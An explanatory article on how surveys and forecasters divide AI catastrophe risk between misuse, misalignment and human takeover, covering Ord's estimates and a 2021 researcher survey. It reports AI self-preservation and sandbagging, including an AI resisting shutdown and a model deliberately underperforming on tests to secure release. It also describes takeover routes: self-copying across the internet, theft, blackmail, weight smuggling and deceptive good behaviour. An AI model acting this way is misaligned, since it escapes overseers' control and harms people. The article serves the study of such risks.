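# How experts and forecasters divide the risk of AI catastrophe between misuse and misalignment

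## Misuse, misalignment and what a split between them measures

An estimate of AI risk is the probability a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe for humanity. Individual researchers have published such estimates since at least 2008. Organisers of surveys and forecasting tournaments have since collected them from larger groups, including machine-learning researchers, domain experts (chosen for their knowledge of a risk, not for a forecasting record) and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-term questions). Most gave one number for all AI risk. Fewer divided it by cause, usually into harm that people do with AI and harm that AI systems do against people's wishes.

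Misuse means people deliberately using AI that does what they ask in order to cause harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, give the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.)

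An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless laboratory example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but it had learned a different goal from the one the researchers intended.

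Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, whatever the motive, and that regaining control is very difficult or impossible. One example would be an AI system that copied itself to servers its operators could not reach and kept working there. AI takeover usually refers to misaligned systems gaining lasting power over humanity. In a human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting power over everyone else.

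The split matters for where effort goes because access restrictions, security and user monitoring guard against people with bad intent, while better training and oversight guard against an AI system with aims of its own. The two kinds of work can also conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for making AI follow its operators' goals plausibly raise the risk that those operators will use it to cause a catastrophe.

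### Cases that fit neither cleanly

Shah and colleagues sort harms by which actor, if any, has bad intent, so they need two more areas, mistakes and structural risks, for harms where nobody does. Mistakes are harms that the AI system did not know it would cause, as when an agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks come from the interplay of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The DeepMind team expects severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and it warns that the four areas can overlap and do not cover everything. Other researchers divide the risks differently, and the schemes that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists have between two and six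 categories.

War is the clearest case of a harm that fits neither misuse nor misalignment. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, use the example of nuclear deterrence, which rests on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. AI that made it much easier to track submarines and missiles could put that ability in doubt, and a state that feared losing its weapons would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its motives were defensive. The resulting war might involve no AI at all. AI would have raised the risk of war without anyone misusing it or any AI system malfunctioning.

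Whether a forecaster's estimate counts such a war as misuse depends on the definition used. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a 2021 poll of AI safety researchers, excluded these wars from its "misuse" option. It had a separate option for a war between humans in which deliberate human acts are the immediate cause, and which would not have ended in catastrophe without developments in AI. Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, counts as misuse every existential risk that comes from human decisions rather than autonomous AI, and one of its leading examples is an extinction-level war fought with obedient AI. Two people with the same beliefs about war would therefore report different figures for misuse if they used different definitions.

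A human seizure of power looks more like ordinary misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat it as the central form of AGI misuse. They say people who control a powerful and obedient AGI could take over covertly, or manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders. Martin includes totalitarianism among his misuse scenarios. But Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user acting against the developer's intent, which excludes a company head or a government that turns its own system on the public. This exclusion is one reason some later forecasters list human takeover separately.

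The would-be dictator may also fail because the AI does not do what he wants. Rob Bensinger, commenting on Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), classed this case as an accident, since what someone wanted to do with an AI doesn't matter if the AI will not do it. His test is whether the developers intended the bad result. It works well for the failed dictator but much less well for the nuclear case, where nobody intended the result and no AI system misbehaved.

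A race between developers raises a different difficulty because it sits further back in the chain of causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give Uber's fatal self-driving car crash of 2018 as an example. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors'. If a company under similar pressure released a powerful system without checking its aims, and the system took over, a two-way split would count this as misalignment, since nobody used the AI to do harm.

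Krueger, an AI researcher, objects to the word "accident" in the split between accident and misuse. He argues that a known side effect is not an accident, and that the word leads people to conclude that developers need only be more careful, when incentives push them towards less caution. Another commenter, Seb Farquhar, read him as saying that much of the risk, perhaps most of it, is negligent but unintended, and so lies between accident and misuse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a racing developer puts speed ahead of reducing risk, which raises the danger both from misaligned systems and from people who misuse aligned ones. A forecaster who lists "racing" beside misuse and misalignment is therefore likely to count some scenarios twice.

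Someone could also release an AI in order to do harm. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes distinguished an AGI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on from one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Bengio and colleagues name malice as a possible motive, along with a belief that humans should have less control over AI. Such a system does what its makers asked, so this is misuse rather than misalignment, even though the resulting loss of control could look exactly like an AI takeover.

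Shah and colleagues also imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mentions chains of events in which misuse enables misalignment. Any percentage assigned to misuse or misalignment in such cases is a judgement about which step mattered most.

### Mass death, extinction and disempowerment

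People who disagree about the split often have different events in mind. Mass death means a large part of humanity dies, perhaps a tenth or more, and the survivors may rebuild. Extinction means everyone dies. Permanent disempowerment means people live on, possibly in comfort, but can never again decide their own future. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, so it includes permanent disempowerment but not a disaster from which the world recovers, however many people it kills.

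Loss of control can end in any of these. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts give credence to outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Disempowerment does not require a sudden seizure of power. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the "decisive" catastrophe of the usual takeover story with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller, connected disruptions gradually push society past critical thresholds. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and infer that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. A forecaster who includes these slow losses will have a larger total than one who counts only an AI takeover, and it is far from obvious whether the extra risk belongs under misalignment.

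The 2021 survey's question was carefully worded but still left room for doubt. It asked respondents to count cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A reader pointed out that this seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented, had anyone built one by then. One of the survey's organisers replied on its discussion page that they had meant to include such cases, but that respondents might not have read the question that way.

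### Absolute probability and conditional share

A hypothetical forecaster might put a 10% probability on an AI catastrophe, made up of 6 percentage points for misalignment, 2 for misuse and 2 for human takeover. Those are absolute probabilities. The conditional share of a cause is its probability given that an AI catastrophe happens, so here the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. A second forecaster who assigns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 points has the same shares but thinks a catastrophe is one-tenth as likely.

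The shares also depend on which event counts. Suppose that half of the first forecaster's misalignment points end in extinction, and in the other half people survive under the rule of AI systems. Of her 2 misuse points, one is an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, and the other is a pandemic that kills billions before the survivors rebuild. Her human takeovers are lasting dictatorships without mass killing. She can then give four different splits without changing her mind about anything:

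| Event that counts | Misalignment | Misuse | Human takeover | Total | Conditional shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of these catastrophes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| Mass death, including extinction | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 60 / 40 / 0 |
| Extinction only | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 6 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 67 / 11 / 22 |

When only extinction counts, human takeover drops out and misalignment's share rises from 60% to 75%. Misuse's share depends most on the definition of catastrophe. It is 40% of mass deaths but 11% of existential catastrophes. These numbers are made up, but one would expect the same direction wherever misuse mostly means weapons that kill many people but not everyone.

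The format of the question can also affect the split. If a survey asks separately how likely misuse and misalignment are to contribute to a catastrophe, a scenario such as the smuggled weights counts toward both answers, and the two can add up to more than the total risk of catastrophe. The list of options matters too, because probability answers tend to shift toward an even spread over whatever options are listed, an effect called partition dependence.

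A split is also a poor guide to what would happen if one cause went away. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people can carry out plans with an AGI only if it is aligned enough to follow them. Suppose the invented forecaster thinks that alignment has a 30% chance of failing, with a 20% chance of catastrophe if it does, which gives her 6 points of misalignment risk. Her 4 points of human-caused catastrophe then all lie in the 70% of cases where AI obeys. If she learned that alignment would succeed, her misalignment risk would fall to zero, but her human-caused risk would rise to 4 divided by 0.7, or about 5.7%. Her total would drop by 4.3 points rather than 6. The calculation is too strict in assuming that misuse is impossible without full alignment, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a tradeoff that varies with the context, but the two risks can still move in opposite directions.

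### Medians and means

Most surveys summarise a group's answers with the median, the middle answer when they are ordered from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five people answer 1, 1, 2, 2 and 50, the median is 2 and the mean is 11.2. If the last person had answered 2 instead, the median would still be 2, but the mean would be 1.6. Survey teams tend to prefer the median for small probabilities because a single high answer can raise the mean this much.

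Medians have a cost, though, when the answers are parts of a whole. Here are three respondents who each divide 100% of the risk among three causes:

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Human takeover | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 80 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Respondent B | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Respondent C | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Mean | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |

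Every column holds two 10s and an 80, so every median is 10, and the medians sum to 30. All three respondents think that one cause dominates, but they disagree about which, and taking the median discards the high answer in each column. Scaling these medians up to 100 would give each cause a third, which is not what any of the three respondents thinks. Medians can also sum to more than 100. If the answers were (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), every median would be 50 and they would sum to 150. Means always sum to 100 if each person's answers do, because the sum of the means equals the mean of the sums.

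When respondents differ about the total risk, misalignment's mean share depends on whether one averages their shares or their probabilities. Suppose one person puts 50% on an AI catastrophe, with 45 points of it from misalignment, and another puts 1% on it, with 0.2 points from misalignment. Their conditional shares are 90% and 20%, which average to 55%. Averaging their absolute probabilities first and then taking the share gives misalignment 89%, because the more worried respondent accounts for nearly all of the combined probability. The 55% figure gives equal weight to each person's view of what would cause a catastrophe, while the 89% figure is misalignment's share of their average estimated risk. Readers cannot work out either figure from a survey that publishes only the median for each cause.

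## Toby Ord's table and the estimates before it, 2008–2020

An early set of figures that puts AI beside deliberate mass killing comes from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. Participants filled in an informal survey with their best guesses at how likely different disasters were before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers. These are the ones that bear on the split:

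| Cause of the deaths | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

AI ties for first place as a cause of extinction, but for disasters that kill a million people it ranks below every kind of weapon in the table. Its figure is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction. Taken at face value, this means a superintelligent AI that killed a billion people would almost certainly kill everyone, whereas most engineered pandemics of that size would leave survivors. The figures are medians of separate answers, though, so perhaps no single respondent held that view.

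Sandberg and Bostrom asked separately about nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents, and respondents thought the weapons ten times as likely to end humanity. For AI, they asked only about the total killed by superintelligent AI, which would include deaths caused by a system acting on its own and by one following a tyrant's orders, so the 5% estimate cannot be divided between misuse and misalignment. Some respondents evidently had misuse in mind. A few recommended crash programmes to make sure that technologies such as AI ended up in the right hands, and several named a totalitarian world government as a risk missing from the list.

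The median for extinction from any cause was 19%. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers not to rely heavily on the results. They had omitted blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and they suspected unpacking bias, the tendency to give something a higher total probability when a questionnaire breaks it into parts. The respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophes, so they were probably also more worried about them than most experts.

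Two larger surveys followed before 2020, and neither divided AI risk by cause. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look at Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), Müller and Bostrom approached 550 people between 2012 and 2014 who had some claim to expertise in AI. Philosophers of AI and others in speculative fields gave about a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe, and technical researchers gave about 7%. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, was 5%.

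### Ord's table

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's whole future, in 2020. One of its tables gives his estimate of the chance that each threat will cause an existential catastrophe, including an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, in the next hundred years. Ord dates a catastrophe from the point when nobody can prevent it any longer, even if the deaths come later. Leaving out asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars, which are all at 1 in 10,000 or less, the table reads:

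| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

The "other" row in Ord's table covers permanent dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The rows add up to about 19%, slightly more than his total of 1 in 6, and rounding could explain the gap. Ord estimates that unaligned AI is three times as likely as engineered pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe.

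### How Ord reaches 1 in 10

Ord explained the arithmetic in a 2020 interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation of which he has been a trustee since its foundation. He put the chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%, and the chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do at about 20%. Multiplying the two gives 10%.

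Ord bases his 50% on the views of the wider field. The AI chapter of his book, reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, starts from the 2016 survey, in which more than 300 machine-learning researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Taken literally, that implies a chance well over 50% for the whole century, so Ord's figure is lower than the survey supports. He told 80,000 Hours that both the typical AI expert and the public put the chance for the century at about 50%, and that anyone with a wildly different number would have to explain why.

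The 20% is much more of a judgement call. Ord argues that people control the fate of chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, and that a system more intelligent than people would end that advantage. The researchers trying to give such systems human values find the work extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. He therefore finds it hard to put the chance of coming through safely above 80%.

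Ord describes how an AI agent might learn to pursue a flawed copy of human values, since developers often train agents by rewarding them for certain results and nobody can yet write down or infer everything people care about. A sufficiently intelligent agent would then resist being switched off, gather resources and hide its intentions in order to get more reward. In one possible route to power that Ord sketches, the AI copies itself across the internet, takes over millions of insecure computers, steals money from the bank accounts on them, and pays or blackmails people to act for it. He points out that human criminals have already done each of these things.

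Ord's 1 in 10 estimate includes outcomes in which such an AI leaves people alive but with no say in their own future. He suggests it might keep them alive because they would be the most interesting thing it had access to. His estimate for extinction alone would therefore be below 1 in 10, but he doesn't say how far below.

Ord is only partly reassured by the argument that nobody would switch on an AI that dangerous, because states built nuclear arsenals knowing what they could do. He also expects the evidence to stay ambiguous, with some developers putting the danger at 50% and others at 2%, and he expects those who think it is small to go ahead. His figures already assume that people will respond to warning signs and near misses. If people kept mostly ignoring the dangers, he would put the total risk from all causes at about 1 in 3 instead of 1 in 6.

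### Why engineered pandemics come lower

In Ord's table, the risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times the risk from natural ones. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of natural disease, so the risk from natural pandemics cannot be much higher than 1 in 10,000 per century. Engineered diseases are more dangerous because someone may design them to kill as many people as possible.

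The people most able to cause a catastrophe with an engineered pathogen tend not to want to. Ord thinks little of the risk comes from scientists who make pathogens more infectious for research, because the pathogens they produce are not very different from wild strains. Military programmes have the resources to do far worse, but they presumably want weapons that spare their own side. A cult that wanted to kill everyone would have much less money and skill. Ord still expects small groups like this to account for more of the 1 in 30 risk over the century than states, because techniques that at first require a Nobel-level scientist can be used by students within about a year. As more people gain the ability, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to use it.

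A superintelligent AI with the wrong aims would have both a motive and the means to end humanity. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, said that a disease must reach people in remote places and on submarines to end humanity, whereas an AI would be trying to reach them. Ord agreed that this makes the later steps easier to picture, at least at a very high level.

Ord accepts that the lack of precedent also raises his AI estimate. Long experience of a danger usually shows that the worst outcomes are rare, and there is no such experience for AI. His nuclear estimate shows how much difference such evidence can make. He multiplies a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war this century by a 2% chance that the war would end humanity's potential. He keeps the second number low largely because scientists who study nuclear winter do not see how it could kill everyone. Researchers on AI alignment gave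 him no similar reassurance, and his corresponding number for AI is 20%.

### Where misuse of obedient AI falls

The table has no row for people who use obedient AI to cause a catastrophe. Ord's chapter does name "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems" among the other threats, along with a slow slide into a future that AI systems control. He says that experts disagree about which threat is greatest, and that he focused on an AI seizing control because he finds it the most plausible.

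It is unclear whether the 1 in 10 includes these other threats. If "unaligned" means any AI that does not serve humanity as a whole, it covers an AI loyal to a dictator. The derivation favours a narrower reading, because its second step is the chance that humans fail to stay in charge after creating something more intelligent than themselves, and humans would still be in charge if a dictator controlled an obedient AI.

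On the narrower reading, AI misuse falls under several other rows. AI that helps a terrorist design a pathogen belongs under engineered pandemics, where Ord placed it in 2024. A lasting dictatorship that relies on AI would fit among the permanent dystopias in the "other" row. If so, Ord gives it less than 1 in 50, since it shares that row with nanotechnology and several other dangers. An AI-triggered nuclear war would fall under nuclear war. But Ord did not assign any of these cases to a row in 2020, and the table does not yield a figure for AI misuse.

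Some cases are hard to classify on either reading. Ord warns that certain developers will build AI to win wars or maximise profits, with little attention to ethics, and that their systems may be much more dangerous. His 1 in 10 estimate would include a catastrophe in which such a system escaped its makers' control, but probably not one in which it kept obeying them while they conquered everyone else.

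### What Ord has said since

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reconsidered four of the risks. He repeated the 2020 figures and said none had changed much, given that he had usually rounded them to the nearest factor of ten. He thought climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed.

On pandemics, he said that language models such as ChatGPT could help people with bad intentions engineer and spread pathogens. He saw this as speeding up the existing spread of biological skills rather than as a new kind of danger, but said it would increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed these abilities. He weighed this against much faster vaccine development and promising work on cleaner air and early detection of new pathogens.

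His view of AI had changed more. In 2020 the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned by pursuing a score, and his takeover scenario assumed something similar. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which are not inherently agents, so the scenario no longer applied directly. Their training data also included a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. Ord thought the problem had shifted from giving AI enough information about human values to making it care about them. He expected people would be able to build agents out of language models, though he hoped governments might restrict the most advanced ones. He was more worried than before about the race between large companies, but encouraged by governments' new interest in AI safety.

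By November 2025 Ord had lost some of that comfort. In Metacast's interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he said it was "quite sad" that developers had started training language models by reward again, which made them more like agents. He described tests in which an OpenAI model reasoned that it was probably being assessed and deliberately did badly, because it had been told that too high a score would prevent its release. In his book he had called AI the most speculative of the major risks. He now said the case was "certainly less speculative", though he added that some bright people in the field still think it overblown. The interview also covers bioweapons and seizures of power by people, two dangers for which his 2020 table had no AI row.

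### How much weight the numbers can bear

Ord told 80,000 Hours that the figures in his table are his own subjective estimates and that nothing in the book would compel a reader to accept them. He said he included them because it seemed almost irresponsible to write a book about risk and describe it only in words. He uses "probability" to mean the degree of belief that the evidence supports, since nobody can observe how often humanity ends. He says in the book that the figures are the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

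For AI, even a factor of three in each direction seems too confident, since it gives a range of only 3.3% to 30%. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a reasonable estimate of the chance that humanity loses control, once a more intelligent system exists, might lie anywhere from 5% to 95%. Multiplied by his 50% chance that such a system is built, that gives a total between 2.5% and 47.5%.

Ord also said that a person who put AI risk at 2% would not disagree with him much, and that the same actions would make sense at 2% and at 10%. That is fair for deciding whether to take AI seriously, but less so for the split, because at 2% AI would fall below engineered pandemics, which he put at 1 in 30. His own margin of a factor of three also allows this, since it puts AI as low as 3.3% and engineered pandemics as high as 10%. The order of his two largest named risks is therefore a good deal less certain than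 it looks in the table.

*Critical Review of The Precipice* goes further and argues that neither AI nor engineered pandemics poses nearly as high a risk as Ord says. The review stresses that the size of the numbers matters to his thesis, because his claim that the present is a uniquely dangerous period in history depends on the risks being high. One could still believe that the world should do more about existential risk at almost any level of danger.

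Other readers have asked why smaller engineered disasters are not already common if engineered pandemics have a 3% chance of ending humanity's prospects. The usual answer is that the technology is still developing, so the absence of small disasters so far is weak evidence about later ones. Another answer for AI, which fits the 2008 medians, is that a system able and willing to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone. That answer applies to a takeover, but an AI that helped a terrorist could easily cause a disaster of intermediate size. The lack of such disasters may therefore be stronger evidence about misuse than about misalignment.

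The most quantitative challenge to Ord's table concerns risks other than AI. In the online discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, Vasco Grilo estimated the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, roughly 840,000 times lower than the rate he inferred from the table. Part of the gap arises because Ord's estimates also include outcomes other than extinction. Another commenter replied that such a low estimate requires extreme confidence in one's model, and that giving even slight weight to a more pessimistic model would raise it enormously. Grilo answered that a model's predictions should affect how much weight it gets, and that the record of past wars is evidence against high estimates. His argument relies on centuries of data on war deaths, and no comparable data exist for an AI takeover.

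The 2008 survey gives Ord's figures less independent support than it might seem to. Like Ord, it ranks AI above engineered pandemics, with medians of 5% and 2%. But the survey came from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Ord worked when he wrote the book, so he and some of the respondents may have been drawing on the same arguments.

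## AI safety researchers divide the risk, 2020–2021

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to divide the risk from AI by cause. Some were independent, and the rest worked at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to align advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. Seventy-five (56%) replied. The organisers published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in June 2021. They kept the full results private, although Astral Codex Ten described some of them.

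The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI ever causes an existential catastrophe was only about 10%, even though they already worked on AI risk and would be expected to worry about it more than other experts. Ord gave the same figure for unaligned AI alone over the next hundred years. The respondents' mean estimate was 23%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Their median for the next 50 years was 5%.

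### Five scenarios and a catch-all

The organisers then asked respondents to suppose that an AI existential catastrophe had happened, and to say how likely each of five scenarios, or something else, was to have caused it. The answers are therefore shares conditional on a catastrophe.

| Scenario | What happens | Who directs the harm |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world | AI |
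| Influence-seeking AI | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough, people die out or permanently lose all influence over the future | AI |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future | AI |
| War | People fight a war that would not have ended in catastrophe without developments in AI | People |
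| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally misuse AI, outside such a war | People |
| Other | Anything else | Not specified |

The first scenario comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the next two come from *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the influence-seeking scenario, an AI system that seeks power has good reason to behave well while people can switch it off, because good behaviour keeps it running and earns it more responsibility. Then something weakens human control, and many such systems stop cooperating at the same time.

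Astral Codex Ten illustrates the easy-to-measure scenario with a police robot built to reduce the crime rate, which might do so by making crimes harder to report. As AI systems take over more of society, the official numbers keep improving while conditions get worse. This can happen without any system seeking power or being hostile to anyone. The scenario counts as misalignment because the systems pursue aims that nobody intended, but people also keep choosing to rely on them. A reader who saw it mainly as bad government would move about a sixth of the total risk out of the misalignment category.

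The blog suggests that war might start if a country with a lead in military AI attacked before its rivals caught up, or if the rivals struck first. Its examples of misuse are terrorists with new weapons, a dictatorship that uses AI to permanently crush dissent, and billionaires who become a permanent ruling class. The last two are human takeovers, so the survey's "misuse" covers much more than attacks by rogue users. The survey did not ask about takeovers separately, whereas a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders asked about them more directly.

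### An almost even split

Respondents gave every named scenario about the same probability:

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five named scenarios | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Other | 20% | 25% |

The organisers also added up each person's answers for the three scenarios with misaligned AI, and the median of those totals was 50%. The three published medians add up to only 30% to 37.5%, because the median of people's totals need not equal the sum of the medians. The organisers published no such total for war and misuse, so comparing the 50% with the separate medians for those two scenarios would greatly overstate misalignment's lead.

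The means allow a fairer comparison. If each named scenario gets 16.5%, the middle of the published range, and the total is scaled to 100%, misaligned AI receives about 46% of the risk, people 31% and other causes 23%. The published means need scaling because they add up to slightly more than 100%. Rounding could only just explain the excess. A likelier reason is that the organisers asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so different people answered for different scenarios.

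Individual respondents' views were less balanced. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios and 64% did so for at least three. A quarter of respondents gave "Superintelligence" 5% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more.

The organisers also measured the average distance of the answers from the mean, which was between 9 and 18 percentage points depending on the scenario. It would have been zero if everyone had agreed, and about 28 if the respondents had belonged to six equal camps, each certain of a different cause.

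Respondents generally had little confidence in their own estimates. The median was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about a fair die). They also slightly favoured the risks closest to their own work. According to Astral Codex Ten, people in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, and people in technical work gave more to misalignment, with a difference on the order of 10% versus 15%. The blog's author read these figures off graphs that were hard to make out.

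Respondents also did not divide neatly into misalignment and misuse camps. When Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, asked about this, Clarke replied that the correlations between scenarios were weak. He thought they might have been stronger without the one-hour rule.

Most respondents (69%) said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. The organisers warned that these respondents might find a sudden takeover by one system as plausible as before, but now think that some other catastrophe would happen first.

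### Would another list have given another split?

The means for the five named scenarios were 15% to 18%, close to the 16.7% each would get from an even spread over the six options. One would expect this if the list itself had shaped the answers, so the result may partly reflect partition dependence.

Psychologists have documented the effect since the 1970s. In a 1978 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. When they removed some of the causes, people moved far too little of the missing probability to "all other problems".

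Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed as an explanation that people begin by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know about the differences. The starting point is one sixth with six events and one quarter with four. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis show it.

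The list does not have to be written out, either. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, discusses the question of whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. Wording that makes people think of two cases, hotter or not hotter, pulls their answers towards a half, while wording that makes them compare Sunday with each of the other six days pulls their answers towards a seventh. People who gave a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number still showed the bias, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*.

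A simple version of the Fox and Clemen account makes it possible to estimate how large the effect could be here. Suppose that each answer is a weighted average of an even spread and the person's real belief:

answer = *w* × (1/6) + (1 − *w*) × belief

The value of *w* ranges from 0, if the list had no influence on the respondent, to 1, if the respondent simply split the probability equally among the six options. Because a respondent's own belief in a scenario cannot be less than zero, their answer for it cannot be less than *w*/6. At least one scenario got 5% or less from 77% of the respondents. For them, *w*/6 is at most 5%, so *w* is at most 0.3.

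If *w* was 0.3 for everyone, the 46% for misaligned AI corresponds to an average belief of 44%, which is hardly different. The averages therefore came out even mainly because the answers of people who favoured one scenario offset those of people who favoured another.

The list could still have mattered for the split, because three of the named scenarios were about misaligned AI and only two were about people. With the same beliefs and the same *w* of 0.3, other lists would have produced these answers:

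| Options on the list | Misaligned AI | People | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual list: three for misaligned AI, two for people, one other | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| One for misaligned AI, two for people, one other | 39% | 36% | 26% |
| One for misaligned AI, four for people (war, terrorists, dictators, oligarchs), one other | 36% | 41% | 23% |

Misalignment falls ten points from the top row to the bottom row, where it ranks below human-directed causes. This is close to a worst case because 0.3 is an upper limit for most respondents, though the remaining 23% may have relied more heavily on the list. The model also simplifies the psychology. A direct test would give different lists to randomly chosen halves of the same group, but Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave everyone the same list.

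The organisers concluded from the similar medians that the other scenarios deserved more work, because respondents thought them about as likely as "Superintelligence", which had received far more study. The wide disagreement among respondents supports this conclusion whether or not the list of scenarios affected their answers. The similar medians are weaker support, since a slight tendency towards middling answers would bring the medians closer together.

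### The missing scenarios and the missing reasons

"Other" received the highest median, 20%, and the format is less likely to explain this result. The fault-tree study suggests that people assign too little probability to causes that a list leaves out, so if anything the respondents may have thought the unnamed causes even likelier than they said. Some respondents described such causes in written comments, and most of the scenarios they described had no public write-up at the time.

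It is unclear how the "other" answers would divide between people and AI. *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, which Clarke published in 2022, gives an idea of what the five scenarios omitted. One entry is "value erosion", in which competition shapes the future and leaves humanity powerless without AI systems taking control. In another, the "lame" future, people use AI to fix their institutions or values in place for a very long time and choose badly. Neither involves a misaligned system or a malicious person. The classification also includes stable totalitarianism, which some respondents may have counted as misuse and others as "other".

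The organisers acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped. In trial runs, one tester would suggest changing whether the scenarios were mutually exclusive, and the next would ask to change it back. Several respondents later objected to the overlap. In the online discussion, one of the organisers advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", as an indication of which scenarios people find plausible.

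In 2023 a commenter, Maxime Riche, used the survey's probabilities to estimate that work on cooperation was about half as important as work on the hard version of AI alignment. Clarke objected that the respondents were very uncertain, that the scenarios overlapped and that fields of work do not correspond one to one with scenarios. Better cooperation, for instance, would probably reduce the risk of both war and catastrophic misalignment. Riche answered that large uncertainty was no reason to throw away the best numbers available. That is a fair point as long as nobody treats a factor of two as meaningful.

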